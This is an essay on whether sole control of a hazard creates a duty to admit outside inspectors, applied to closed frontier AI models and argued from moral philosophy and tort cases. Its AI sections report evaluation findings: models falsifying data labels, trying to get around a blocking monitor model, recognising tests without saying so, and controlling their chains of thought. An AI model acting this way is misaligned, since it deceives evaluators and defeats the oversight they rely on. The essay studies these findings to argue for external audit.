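# Does Sole Control of a Hazardous System Create a Duty to Let Outsiders Inspect It?

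## The question and the words it needs

Some dangerous things can be inspected and repaired only by their owners. A tenant cannot look at the boiler in a landlord's locked cellar, and people who live beside a chemical plant cannot test its valves. Does the owner owe them only safe equipment, or also the chance to send in an expert to inspect it? Courts and arms inspectors have long dealt with versions of this question. It now arises for artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models mostly keep them on their own computers and sell access over the internet.

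### Three views of one model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Astra is a frontier model, meaning one at or near the most capable level of its time. It is also a closed model, meaning that OpenAI keeps the weights to itself and everyone else uses the model through OpenAI's service. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model responds. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra with the right tools can work largely on its own to discover security flaws that nobody knew about and turn them into working attacks, even against many systems with strong defences. OpenAI rates this ability "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level in cybersecurity.

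OpenAI can examine Astra closely. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with the model, describes tests with the production safeguards switched off. Whenever Astra uses tools inside the company, including during training, software monitors check its chain of thought, the working text it produces before it answers. Staff also took 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI and had Astra redo the last step of each, which produced 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. They also ran Astra with its reasoning turned off, a setting OpenAI has no current plans to offer. The company can act on what it finds by retraining the model, stopping a job midway, or making Astra refuse more requests from users it has flagged as risky.

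A paying user can send a model prompts and read its replies, but cannot see its chain of thought. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had access to Astra's visible chain of thought for two of its three days of testing. It had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already launched, so it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for some comparisons.

Users also cannot easily tell what stands between them and the model. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in building rival frontier models. A reader in the Hacker News thread *System Card* quoted the original description, under which these safeguards, unlike the others, would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic changed this two days after the release, according to the change log in its *System Card* (2026). Such requests now go to an older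 model, and the company's apps notify the user. Customers learned of both arrangements because Anthropic disclosed them, but *Behold Mythos!*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, listed the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Without the developer's help, a government sees only what a customer sees, though unlike a customer it can stop the sale. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a software vendor's archive page, says access to both models was cut off on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. (Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, for selected partners.) Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, also attributes the withdrawal to government directives. Officials can issue such an order without inspecting the model. Government testers who have seen more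 than customers can have had the developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had access to Astra's raw chain of thought, and its findings appear in OpenAI's own document.

### Sole control

An owner has sole control of a hazard when only the owner can examine it, alter it and keep others away from it. One party usually holds all three powers, but a party can hold some without the others. The June directive kept people away from a model that the government had not built and could not alter. Apollo could examine Astra for three days but could not change it. A customer who fine-tunes a closed model (trains it a little further through a hosted service) alters its behaviour without seeing the weights.

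An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, examine and change. On the day of release, its developer gives up most of each of the three powers and cannot take them back. The developer may keep some of them because the training data and internal test results can stay private long after the weights are public. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, confine their proposals largely to closed models because much of what they propose is meant to overcome obstacles to access that open weights do not always present.

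The only party able to examine a system may still not understand it well. For example, OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has become better at controlling its own chain of thought. That control makes the chain of thought less trustworthy as evidence of what the model is doing.

The power to exclude outsiders also depends on how well the system is secured. Organisations that want the newer Mythos 5.2 must apply through Anthropic's verification programmes, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but a hostile state would not apply. Anthropic thought that a determined, sophisticated and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Sole control therefore reliably excludes only outsiders who follow the access rules, including inspectors.

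### What an owner might owe

The landlord with the boiler in the cellar might have any of four duties. The first is to make the boiler safe, which means repairing it. The second is to inspect it, even when nothing seems wrong. The third is to report the findings to the tenants. The fourth is a duty of access, which means letting qualified outsiders inspect the boiler. Words like "transparency" and "accountability" tend to blur these duties, but a landlord can fulfil the first three without ever letting an outsider in, or can admit every inspector and ignore their recommendations.

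AI developers have taken on part of each duty. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards even when only its own staff use Astra, which is a duty to make safe. OpenAI also practises self-inspection by holding a new model back from internal use until it has undergone an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to publishing a risk analysis whenever a new model is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. Anthropic also admits outside evaluators to test versions of its models with and without the training that makes them refuse harmful requests, but it conducted most evaluations of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in-house.

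Reporting and access are the easiest of these to confuse, because the reports have grown so long. The card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a Norwegian research centre, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not to evaluate the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes section by section through the second card after that one. He agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but could not tell what test result would have crossed it. A careful reader can find a gap like that in a report, but filling it takes either access or the developer's cooperation.

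A duty can also rest on different footings:

- A moral duty binds because of what the owner owes other people, whether or not anyone can enforce it.
- A duty in common law is one that judges have worked out case by case, and a court usually applies it after someone has suffered harm and sued.
- A duty in statute comes from a legislature, which can settle in advance who inspects, when, and what a refusal costs.
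- A voluntary promise binds on terms that the promisor chose and can usually rewrite.

The wording often hides which kind of duty is meant. OpenAI writes that its framework "requires" safeguards, but this is a requirement OpenAI set for itself. Such promises can still have an effect, since Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access work as "soft law" and affect what formal oversight can later demand. Much of the access that outsiders have today depends on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Whether a developer has a duty of access at a given time may therefore depend on which of the four kinds of duty is meant.

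### Evaluation, audit and forms of access

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a developer's claims are true and its practices meet a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for companies as well as models, and "verification" only for confirming a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into a training run. An audit, in their sense, includes both evaluation and verification and depends on deep, secure access to non-public information.

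For example, Apollo evaluated Astra by giving it a simulated research job and counting how often it falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI states that it encrypts saved copies of Astra and monitors every internal job in which the model uses tools. Test runs cannot confirm either statement. An auditor would have to examine the storage systems and the monitoring logs, and probably talk to the engineers who run them.

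How much an outsider can learn depends on the access the developer gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and adds two of its own, outside-the-box and "de facto white-box".

Black-box access is permission only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. An outsider with this access can check a published score on a public test. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a public set of medical questions, because of a misconfigured run. An outsider who reran the test might have caught the error first. But when a request fails, a tester with black-box access cannot find out whether the model refused it or a filter in front of the model blocked it, because the tester cannot study the two separately.

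White-box access is permission to examine a model's weights and internal activity. Casper and colleagues also include permission to fine-tune the model. An evaluator with this access can investigate whether a model that behaves well in a test has recognised the test without mentioning it. This matters for results like Apollo's. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being under evaluation in about half of the samples. Partly for that reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Reading the chain of thought reveals only awareness that the model puts into words. Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and reports that such awareness is significant and "not always verbalized".

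Inspecting a model's weights, however, will not show whether a test was built before or after the model was trained. One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model tries to get around a second model that has blocked its command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI says that it built this test after Astra's training had ended. If so, the result is some evidence of how Astra behaves in unfamiliar situations. It would be much weaker evidence if the test had been part of the training.

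Outside-the-box access covers the records and people around a model: training data, logs, internal test results and staff. It can also show whether a company left out unfavourable findings. In *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration extended the list to how a company makes decisions about design, testing and release, while accepting that some evaluations need no help from the developer. But records contain only what somebody thought to record. Finding out how Astra would act in a situation nobody has tried requires running the model, and outside-the-box access alone does not include permission to prompt it.

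Casper and colleagues use "grey-box access" for the range of partial views of a model's workings, which probably includes a visible chain of thought. One form close to full access, which they call de facto white-box access, lets auditors run whatever procedures they like on the model, and so see nearly everything, but not copy its weights.

### The argument in steps

With these terms the case for a duty of access can take a form that is open to testing one premise at a time.

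1. The owner has sole control of the hazard. For a closed frontier model, the owner is the developer.
2. The hazard poses a grave risk to other people. Grave refers to the size of the harm and not to its likelihood: Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from Mythos 5 in the making of novel chemical and biological weapons as low, but higher than for any of its earlier models and significantly uncertain.
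3. An owner in that position must find out how dangerous the hazard is and make it acceptably safe.
4. The people at risk are owed good grounds for believing that the owner has done so, in addition to its being done.
5. The owner's own inspections and reports cannot supply those grounds, because the owner gains from a favourable result and nobody else can check it.
6. Inspection by qualified outsiders with enough access can supply them, and nothing less intrusive would do as well.
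7. On suitable terms, such inspection would not cost more than the assurance is worth, counting trade secrets, delay, and the danger that the inspection itself lets the hazard out.

Therefore the owner has a duty of access.

People who resist the conclusion dispute different premises. Someone who thinks a landlord owes tenants a sound boiler and nothing more rejects the fourth premise but can accept the first three. Someone who trusts a signed report, perhaps because a false one would bring ruinous penalties, rejects the fifth. The sixth is mostly a factual claim about inspectors, so what inspectors have caught and missed elsewhere is directly relevant to it. A developer who fears that visitors will leak the weights disputes the seventh, and may think the duty is real but that the risk of a leak outweighs it.

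The duty in question is a moral one. It could exist even if no court would enforce it, no legislature had enacted it and no company had promised to honour it. Showing that it exists would also not settle who chooses the outsiders or how much of their findings the public gets to read.

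## The moral argument from sole control to outside inspection

A man keeps a sealed tank of toxic gas on his land, beside a village of 500 people. A bad leak would kill some of them. Only he has a key to the enclosure. He checks the valves every month, makes any necessary repairs and tells the villagers, correctly, that the tank is sound. They ask him to let in an engineer, and he refuses. The tank has hurt nobody, no law covers it, and he never promised to allow an inspection. Has he wronged them?

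Moral philosophy suggests three reasons he might owe the village something: the villagers depend on him, he puts them at risk, and he has power over them. Each supports a duty to keep the tank safe fairly directly, but a duty to let outsiders inspect it needs more argument.

### The villagers depend on him

The political philosopher Robert Goodin's central claim in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) is that the more other people's interests depend on what someone chooses and does, the greater that person's special responsibility to protect them (as summarized in the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*). Goodin argues that most people make a moral mistake when they assume that they owe more to relatives, friends and colleagues than to strangers, who get whatever is left over.

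The tank owner has more control over the villagers' safety than anyone else, so he has a duty to keep the gas from escaping. Whether he also has a duty to admit an outside engineer depends on how much protection the engineer would add. That may be very little if the owner is as careful and skilled as he thinks, but it could be a great deal if he has grown used to a noise that an outsider would notice. In this argument, inspection is only a means to safety, and its value depends on how often outsiders catch what owners miss.

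But the villagers need him for facts as well as repairs. Their decisions about whether to stay, where to build the school and whether to practise an evacuation depend on the state of valves that only he can see. Without those facts, they can choose badly even if the tank never leaks.

*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, a post on the same blog, explains that Goodin's main rivals think special responsibilities come only from voluntary undertakings. The owner made no such undertaking to the village, but he did choose to keep the gas there, so an owner who inherited the tank last week is a clearer test. He has neither promised anything nor chosen the site, and the villagers depend on him as they depended on his father. It would be strange if he were free to let the valves rust, which supports Goodin's view, at least on the duty to make the tank safe.

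### He puts them at risk

Many philosophers accept a right against being put at risk, but Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that attempts to define it run into well-known puzzles. An absolute right would ban driving, since every driver slightly raises pedestrians' chance of dying. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, therefore treats it as a prima facie right, which holds unless something overrides it, and looks for the conditions under which it is overridden.

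Hansson considers several rules. Allowing any risk that is outweighed by its total benefit would let the owner endanger the village for the profit of people elsewhere. Requiring each risk to bring a net benefit to each person would again prohibit traffic. He provisionally accepts that others may expose a person to risk only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Under this rule, a villager might have to live near a factory whose goods she never buys, because somebody else lives near the factory that makes the goods she does buy.

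Hansson's rule requires the owner to justify exposing this particular villager, whereas standard risk analysis requires him to justify the total risk to everybody. He also takes on further duties in exchange for overriding her right. *Rights, risks, and residual obligations* (Hansson and Peterson, 2001) lists the major ones: he must compensate people, keep them informed, make improvements, try to learn more about the danger and take a proper attitude towards it. These include repair, self-inspection and reporting, but not letting anyone else in to inspect.

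Contractualists judge acts by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's formula, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if any set of such principles would disallow it. In a passage reproduced in the forum thread *Risks and impositions*, Scanlon considers a principle that allows risky projects as long as those in charge take a certain level of care. Someone seriously injured despite the precautions has an obvious reason to reject this principle, but the people who benefit from such projects may have good reason to reject anything stricter.

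Suppose the village compares two principles. The first lets an owner keep a tank like this if he takes good care of it. The second also requires him to let a competent outsider confirm that he does. A villager can object to the first because she would have to bring up her children beside the tank with only the owner's word that he takes care of it. The owner can object to the second because he would lose an afternoon and have a stranger on his land. Her objection is weightier if those are his only burdens, but it might not be if the visit would reveal his trade secrets to a rival.

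The size of a risk depends partly on how one describes it. Tanks of this make might fail once in 10,000 years, but those with a worn seal once in 50. The owner can quote whichever figure he likes, because nobody else can look at the seal. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that people have a moral duty to describe the risks they impose in a way that is "interpersonally justifiable". *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm*, a paper that disputes part of his view, explains that he measures risk by the evidence a reasonable person would use. By that standard, an owner who has never looked at the seal cannot just cite the average for the make.

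Oberdiek also holds that risk can wrong people by leaving them fewer safe options, as if someone had laid traps across their path. An earlier Jotwell review objects that people regain those options once the risk has passed. That is a fair point about a single reckless act, but the tank is there every day, so its risk doesn't pass in the same way.

### He has power over them

The Romans held that a slave with a kindly master was still unfree, because everything the slave chose to do depended on the master's continuing goodwill. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, builds a theory of freedom on this idea. He imagines someone for whom every door is open, but a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, so the person walks through only by permission. To dominate people, in Pettit's sense, is to have unchecked power to interfere in their choices, whether or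 not one uses it. Interference includes removing an option, making it more burdensome and misrepresenting it.

The tank owner could open the valve, or threaten to. More plausibly, he could skip a year's repairs, or say that the tank is sound when it is not. He could still do any of these things despite his good record. Pettit's test is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and a villager might well hesitate to outbid the owner for a field. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) apply Pettit's theory to risk in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, and describe how people in this position may have to ingratiate themselves with those who endanger them.

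An unintended leak is harder to count as domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers the philosopher Niko Kolodny's objection that if the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination, any group that might gang up on a person already dominates her. Pettit replies that domination requires an actual agent with an actual capacity to interfere, and that the agent must know of that capacity. So an owner who doesn't know that a seal is failing has no power over the village through that seal.

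But he does know that he could neglect the tank without anyone finding out. Pettit counts it as interference to make some cost of an option more likely. Knowingly skipping the maintenance does that to the option of living in the village. So Pettit's theory seems to cover deliberate neglect, but not pure accident. Maheshwari and Nyholm go further and count negligently imposing risk as domination. In one of their cases, employers had cleaners clean offices without telling them that people with the coronavirus had been there.

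It also matters who owns the tank. Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is being below another person in rank, and that a company cannot outrank anyone in this way. If a company owns the tank, his objection no longer applies, but Pettit's still does. This difference matters for frontier models because companies own them.

After an engineer inspects the tank, the owner can still open the valve that night, but he has lost most of his power to misrepresent the tank. Neglect will have consequences for him only if somebody can act on what the engineer finds. That somebody need not be a court, since Pettit allows that social norms and the prospect of ostracism can sometimes restrain the powerful. But on Pettit's theory the villagers have a claim to some check on the owner, and letting an engineer in may not be enough to provide one.

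### From a safe tank to proof, and from proof to access

The owner might accept all this and still say he has done his duty, because the tank is safe. How does not knowing this harm the villagers?

Hansson describes someone who opens a revolver, finds it empty and says they know it is unloaded. If another person then points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger, they can sensibly refuse, even though the evidence is the same, because a mistake could now kill them. The villagers are in a worse position because they have never inspected the system themselves.

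Some invented numbers show how far safety and proof can come apart. Suppose the owner puts the chance of a fatal leak at one in a million a year. A villager thinks there is a 1% chance that he is badly wrong, and that in that case the chance of a leak is one in a thousand. Her own estimate should then be:

(0.99 × 1/1,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/1,000) ≈ 11 in a million

Her doubt about the owner accounts for ten of the eleven chances in a million. If he makes the tank ten times safer by his own estimate, hers only falls to about 10 in a million. If instead an engineer she trusts confirms his figure, and her doubt falls from 1% to 0.1%, her estimate drops to about 2 in a million, even though the tank is unchanged. Hansson argues more generally that for people who are not experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the dominant part of the risk. He adds that people don't have to treat experts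 as infallible to be rational.

The owner can reply that care without proof is enough everywhere else, since nobody asks passing drivers to prove that their brakes work. Maheshwari and Nyholm face a similar objection, because their account seems to condemn driving and even playing frisbee in the park. They answer that such activities give us some reason for complaint, but that the benefits often outweigh it. Driving is also mutual, since most people who bear the risk also impose it on others, whereas the villagers have no tank of their own. So care may well be enough where the danger is small and shared, though it is hard to say how small. Hansson cites Robert Nozick's remark that a tradition which treats stealing a pin as a violation of rights has no obvious place to put a cut-off.

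If the owner does owe proof, he may still be able to provide it without letting anyone in. He could post his maintenance log on the fence, but he writes it himself. He could hire his own engineer, but the villagers would have doubts about someone he pays. A pressure gauge they can read from the road would be better, but somebody would have to go in at least once to check that it really measures the pressure in the tank. He therefore has a duty to give access only when nothing less intrusive would give the villagers good enough grounds, which will be more often the case when a hazard is harder to assess from outside.

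### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose the villagers have an air monitor. *Why bioethics needs a concept*, a paper on vulnerability in medicine and research, reports that definitions of the term often combine a higher risk of harm with a lower capacity to protect oneself. The monitor improves that capacity, especially against slow leaks, which the villagers might otherwise never discover. In one of Hansson's examples, a chemical raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10.0% to 10.5%, and the five extra cases are too few to tell apart from chance. With a monitor, the villagers don't need to count cases of illness to detect a leak, so the owner has little left to prove about slow leaks. But the monitor cannot warn them that a weld is about to burst, so the owner still has a duty to allow inspection for the risk of sudden failure. The villagers are rather like customers of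 a closed model, who can study its outputs but not what produces them.

Now suppose that the owner never lies. This changes the villagers' position only if they know it. They can then take his reports as evidence of what he believes, and he can give them much more of the proof he owes by talking to them. He may still be mistaken, so the case for an engineer now depends on how competent the owner is. Pettit would add that an honest owner, like a kindly master, still has all his power even if he uses it well.

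Insurance can compensate the villagers after a leak, but it does not let them check the valve beforehand. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997), starts from the thought that some risks are permissible only with the other person's consent, while others need no consent but may bring a duty to compensate. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* likewise notes that people often invoke compensation as a necessary part of what justifies useful but risky activities. An insured owner can provide that compensation, but Maheshwari and Nyholm think that people may remain dominated even after receiving money, because the payment does not end their dependence. Insurance would help more if the insurer insisted on sending its own surveyor and the villagers could read the findings. The owner's liability for a leak also gives him a reason to be careful, but the villagers still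 cannot see whether he has been.

A tank that could kill all 500 villagers poses a different problem, which multiplying deaths by probability does not capture. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing 500 people and a one-in-20 chance of killing one both come to 0.05 expected deaths. Hansson accepts such averages for traffic, where accidents are so numerous that the totals come close to the forecast, but he sees no compelling reason to rely on them for unique or very rare events. If a leak killed all the villagers, none would be left to compensate or to benefit from any lesson the owner learned. The owner therefore has to meet any obligation to them before a leak happens, which strengthens the case for proof of safety and for a check by someone else.

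A clumsy inspector can increase the danger. If the yearly chance of a leak is one in 10,000, and opening the enclosure carries the same chance of causing one, an annual visit roughly doubles the risk. The owner could then fairly insist on one very good engineer, or on using instruments instead.

Suppose instead that the tank holds chlorine, which the owner uses to purify the villagers' water. Under Hansson's rule, he can now more easily justify keeping it there, provided that the villagers get a fair share of the benefit. They still have an interest in proof, because they need to know the size of the risk to judge whether the bargain is a good one. Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that residents of Chandler, Arizona, who objected to tests of self-driving cars on their streets, still have a valid complaint even if the cars eventually benefit them, because nobody asked them. The benefit does count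 against expensive inspection, though. If the engineer's visits doubled the price of water, some villagers could reasonably prefer fewer of them.

### What the owner can still say

Property and privacy normally include a right to keep people out, though courts decide how far that right extends in law. Morally, it protects the owner's use of his land and his life on it. It is less clear why it should let him withhold facts about what may happen to people on the other side of the fence. The engineer can inspect the valves without entering the house, and can keep any secret process confidential. The owner can also keep everyone out by getting rid of the gas. If he keeps the gas and refuses inspection, he is asking the villagers to live with a danger they can't assess so that he can have his privacy.

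He can owe an inspection to each of the 500 villagers without having to admit 500 engineers, because one engineer whom they all have reason to trust can satisfy every claim. Hansson does treat each person's claim as separate. In one of his examples, gas is leaking inside a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only competent repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or vent the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 if they send him in and 10 if they vent the gas. Even so, Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker might refuse to send the man in, because it would be unfair to him. Satisfying everyone's claim with one engineer is harder when a hazard threatens strangers all over the world, who will never meet to choose one. Someone, probably a government, then has to choose for them, and they need grounds for trusting that choice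 too.

A third reply is that trust need not rest on checking. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave the BBC's annual Reith Lectures in 2002. According to BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), she thought a new culture of accountability was undermining trust in public institutions by imposing "ever more stringent forms of control". In her fourth lecture, *Trust and Transparency*, O'Neill accepts that transparency can improve trust but argues that it can also add ways to deceive the public. Mary Warnock's review of the published lectures, *New cynics will never flourish* (2002), likewise blames a "trust no one" culture for bad behaviour.

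This objection is partly right. An owner who has to file a weekly form may get better at filling in the form without taking better care of the tank, and audits can become a formality. A man who has looked after the tank faithfully for thirty years may also take the request as an insult, which matters in a small village. But O'Neill's complaint, as the BBC reports it, is about growing controls on the public sector, and her warning about transparency concerns what institutions tell the public. The villagers want one competent person to look at the valves, and that person need only publish a verdict. The villagers would still have to trust the engineer, who, unlike the owner, gains nothing from a favourable answer.

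### Where the duty comes from

If the owner has a duty of access, it could come from his key, from the gas or from a statute.

Sole control cannot create the duty by itself. If the same tank held rainwater, the owner would have just as much control over it, but the villagers would have no claim to see inside. Pettit's theory explains why control seems to matter so much, since under it the villagers can object to the owner's unchecked power even if he is honest. But he has that power over them only because the gas can hurt them.

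On another reading, the hazard creates the duty and sole control determines who bears it. Goodin (1988) defends a general view of this kind in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, arguing that special responsibilities are a way of assigning general duties to particular agents so that they are carried out more effectively. States normally protect their own citizens, but refugees, whom no state protects, still have a claim on everyone else. In the tank case, everyone has some duty to see that the gas does not kill the village, and that duty is assigned to the keyholder because he can do the most about it. If he sells the tank, the duty passes to the buyer. If he gives keys to ten people, the villagers can turn to any of them, and no single refusal keeps the villagers out. If he dies without an heir, the duty falls to whoever can safely break the lock.

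This reading fits the variations best because it explains why the duty grows with the danger and shrinks as the villagers become able to check for themselves. It also allows for partial control. A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer has to arrange for outsiders to see them, but it may still owe outsiders access to the training records it keeps private.

On the last reading, the owner has no duty to give access until a law creates one. Its defenders can point out that morality doesn't settle who picks the engineer, how often the visits happen, who pays, or which parts of the enclosure stay private. An owner cannot comply with a duty that has no settled content. Pettit himself relies on legislation and case law to define people's basic liberties in detail. A law would also bind the next owner, even if he cares little about the village.

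But a legislature needs a reason to pass such a law, and the obvious one is that the villagers are already entitled to better evidence than the owner's word. Until the details are settled, they can't insist on a particular engineer or schedule of visits, but they can insist that the owner agree to some workable arrangement. An owner who refuses every engineer on any terms has not done so, whatever the details should turn out to be.

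## What courts infer when only the owner could have known

Before the tank leaks, the villagers have little basis for a lawsuit. Afterward they can sue, but they have to prove that the owner was careless with equipment none of them has ever seen. English and American judges have faced this problem since at least the 1860s and have found several ways to help the injured person.

### The barrel of flour

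A man was walking past a flour dealer's shop in Liverpool when a barrel fell from an upstairs window and struck his shoulder. He remembered nothing of it. One witness had not noticed the barrel until it hit the man, and another saw it falling but did not know why. The trial judge dismissed the claim because nobody had offered evidence of negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), four judges of the Court of Exchequer reversed this ruling and awarded the man £50. The dealer's barrister argued that the staff might have been lowering the barrel with the utmost care, or that the buyer's men might have been lowering it. Baron Bramwell answered that the injured man could not have known what happened, but the dealer did and "does not think fit to tell the jury". Chief Baron Pollock, who headed the court, thought it "preposterous" to make the victim call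 witnesses from the warehouse. He thought the barrel's fall was enough evidence of negligence, and that the dealer had to prove any facts that pointed the other way.

Pollock's phrase for such cases, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), became the name of the rule that an accident can itself be evidence of negligence if accidents of that kind seldom happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled the cause. Control alone does not justify the inference. The judges agreed that many accidents do not support it, and Pollock accepted that a defendant can stay silent until the other side has produced enough evidence to require an answer. The judges could infer carelessness in the barrel case because everyone knows roughly how barrels behave.

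Lawyers still disagree about how much res ipsa loquitur helps an injured plaintiff. *The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) quotes a scholar who found courts using the phrase to mean an inference, a presumption and "no one thing". An inference allows a jury to find against a defendant who offers no evidence, while a presumption requires it to. Some courts have gone further and made the defendant prove that he was careful, so an owner who doesn't know what went wrong will probably lose. This version would be hard on AI developers, who may have sole control of a model without being able to explain what it did.

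### Kept at the owner's peril

Five years later, English judges made owners liable for harm from some hazards even if they had taken care. Two mill owners had hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir, which stood above some disused mine shafts. The water burst through the loosely filled shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's nearby coal mine. The mill owners didn't know the ground was weak. Their engineer and contractor had apparently noticed the shafts but had not taken reasonable care.

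In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords adopted a rule that Justice Blackburn had set out in the court below. An owner who keeps something on his land that is likely to cause damage if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cranworth added that the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns confined the rule to a "non-natural use" of land, such as storing water that would not otherwise be there. If water had seeped down naturally from the mill owners' land, Fletcher would have had to protect himself.

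Under strict liability, or liability without fault, Fletcher did not need to find out what the engineer had seen. An owner pays whether or not he knew of the danger, so he gains nothing by staying ignorant and has a reason to survey the ground himself. But strict liability gave Fletcher no new right to survey the owner's land. Fletcher had already dug through to the old workings from his own side, so a survey of both properties might have found the danger before the reservoir filled.

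The rule declined in the 20th century "almost to the point of extinction", according to the property magazine Estates Gazette. Courts came to require a special use of land that increases the danger to others, and statutes now govern much hazardous activity, according to teaching material from Oxford University Press.

### Goods that nobody else will test

Donald MacPherson was in his Buick when a wheel collapsed and threw him out. The wheel was made of defective wood. Buick had bought it from another company and had not tested it, though a reasonable inspection could have revealed the defect. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer who had bought the car from it.

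In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to people other than the buyer. The duty applies if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life when badly made and the manufacturer knows that those people will use it "without new tests". Buick bought its wheels from a reputable supplier, and Chief Judge Bartlett noted in dissent that the supplier had delivered 80,000 of them to Buick without one proving defective. Cardozo still required Buick to carry out simple tests of its own, and held that the need for caution grows with the probability of danger.

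This is a duty of self-inspection, and it exists because nobody after the manufacturer will inspect the product. In an earlier New York case, *Losee v. Clute*, a steam boiler had exploded, and the court had not held the manufacturer liable because the buyer had also tested the boiler and the manufacturer knew that his own test was not the final one. Cardozo confined that decision to its special facts, but its logic suggests that a developer might welcome auditors for the wrong reason, since the developer may be able to shift some of the blame if an outsider's test counts as the final one.

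The California Supreme Court's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944) concerned a product that was no longer under its maker's control. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a refrigerator when the fourth exploded and cut her hand badly. A restaurant employee threw the pieces away, so no expert could examine them. Escola told the court that she could not show a specific act of negligence and was relying entirely on res ipsa loquitur.

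In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.*, the bottle had been in the restaurant for at least 36 hours before it exploded, but the court thought it enough that the bottler had exclusive control when filling and inspecting it. Escola had to show that she had handled the bottle carefully and that nothing had damaged it since delivery. An engineer from a glass company testified that manufacturers tested about one new bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, more than nine times the normal pressure, and that these tests were "pretty near" infallible. The bottler reused old bottles without repeating these tests. The explosion was therefore caused by either too much gas or a flaw that somebody could have found, and both suggested carelessness. The bottler produced evidence of its precautions, but the court let the jury decide whether they were good enough. The jury had awarded Escola $2,900, according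 to a later history of the case, also titled *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but not the reasoning. A company can defeat the inference with strong evidence that it took care, and an injured customer can seldom rebut that evidence because she does not know how the factory works. Manufacturing processes are often valuable secrets, he wrote, and "ordinarily either inaccessible to or beyond the ken of the general public". He therefore wanted manufacturers to pay for injuries caused by any defect in goods they sell knowing that nobody will inspect them, even if the manufacturers were careful. Lawyers often trace strict product liability to this opinion, according to *Commentary on Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. of Fresno* (2020).

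Traynor starts from much the same facts as the argument for a duty of access, but his remedy doesn't require the company to reveal its factory's secrets. The company pays the injured person, insures itself and spreads the cost over everything it sells. This is sensible when a bottle explodes, because a bottling company can afford to compensate an injured waitress.

### The unconscious patient

Joseph Ybarra had his appendix removed in 1939 and woke with a sharp pain near his right shoulder, then developed paralysis and muscle wasting. He sued the doctors and nurses who had looked after him, but he had been unconscious and could not say who had hurt him, or with what. The defendants had different employers, and they argued that he had not shown that any one of them had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury.

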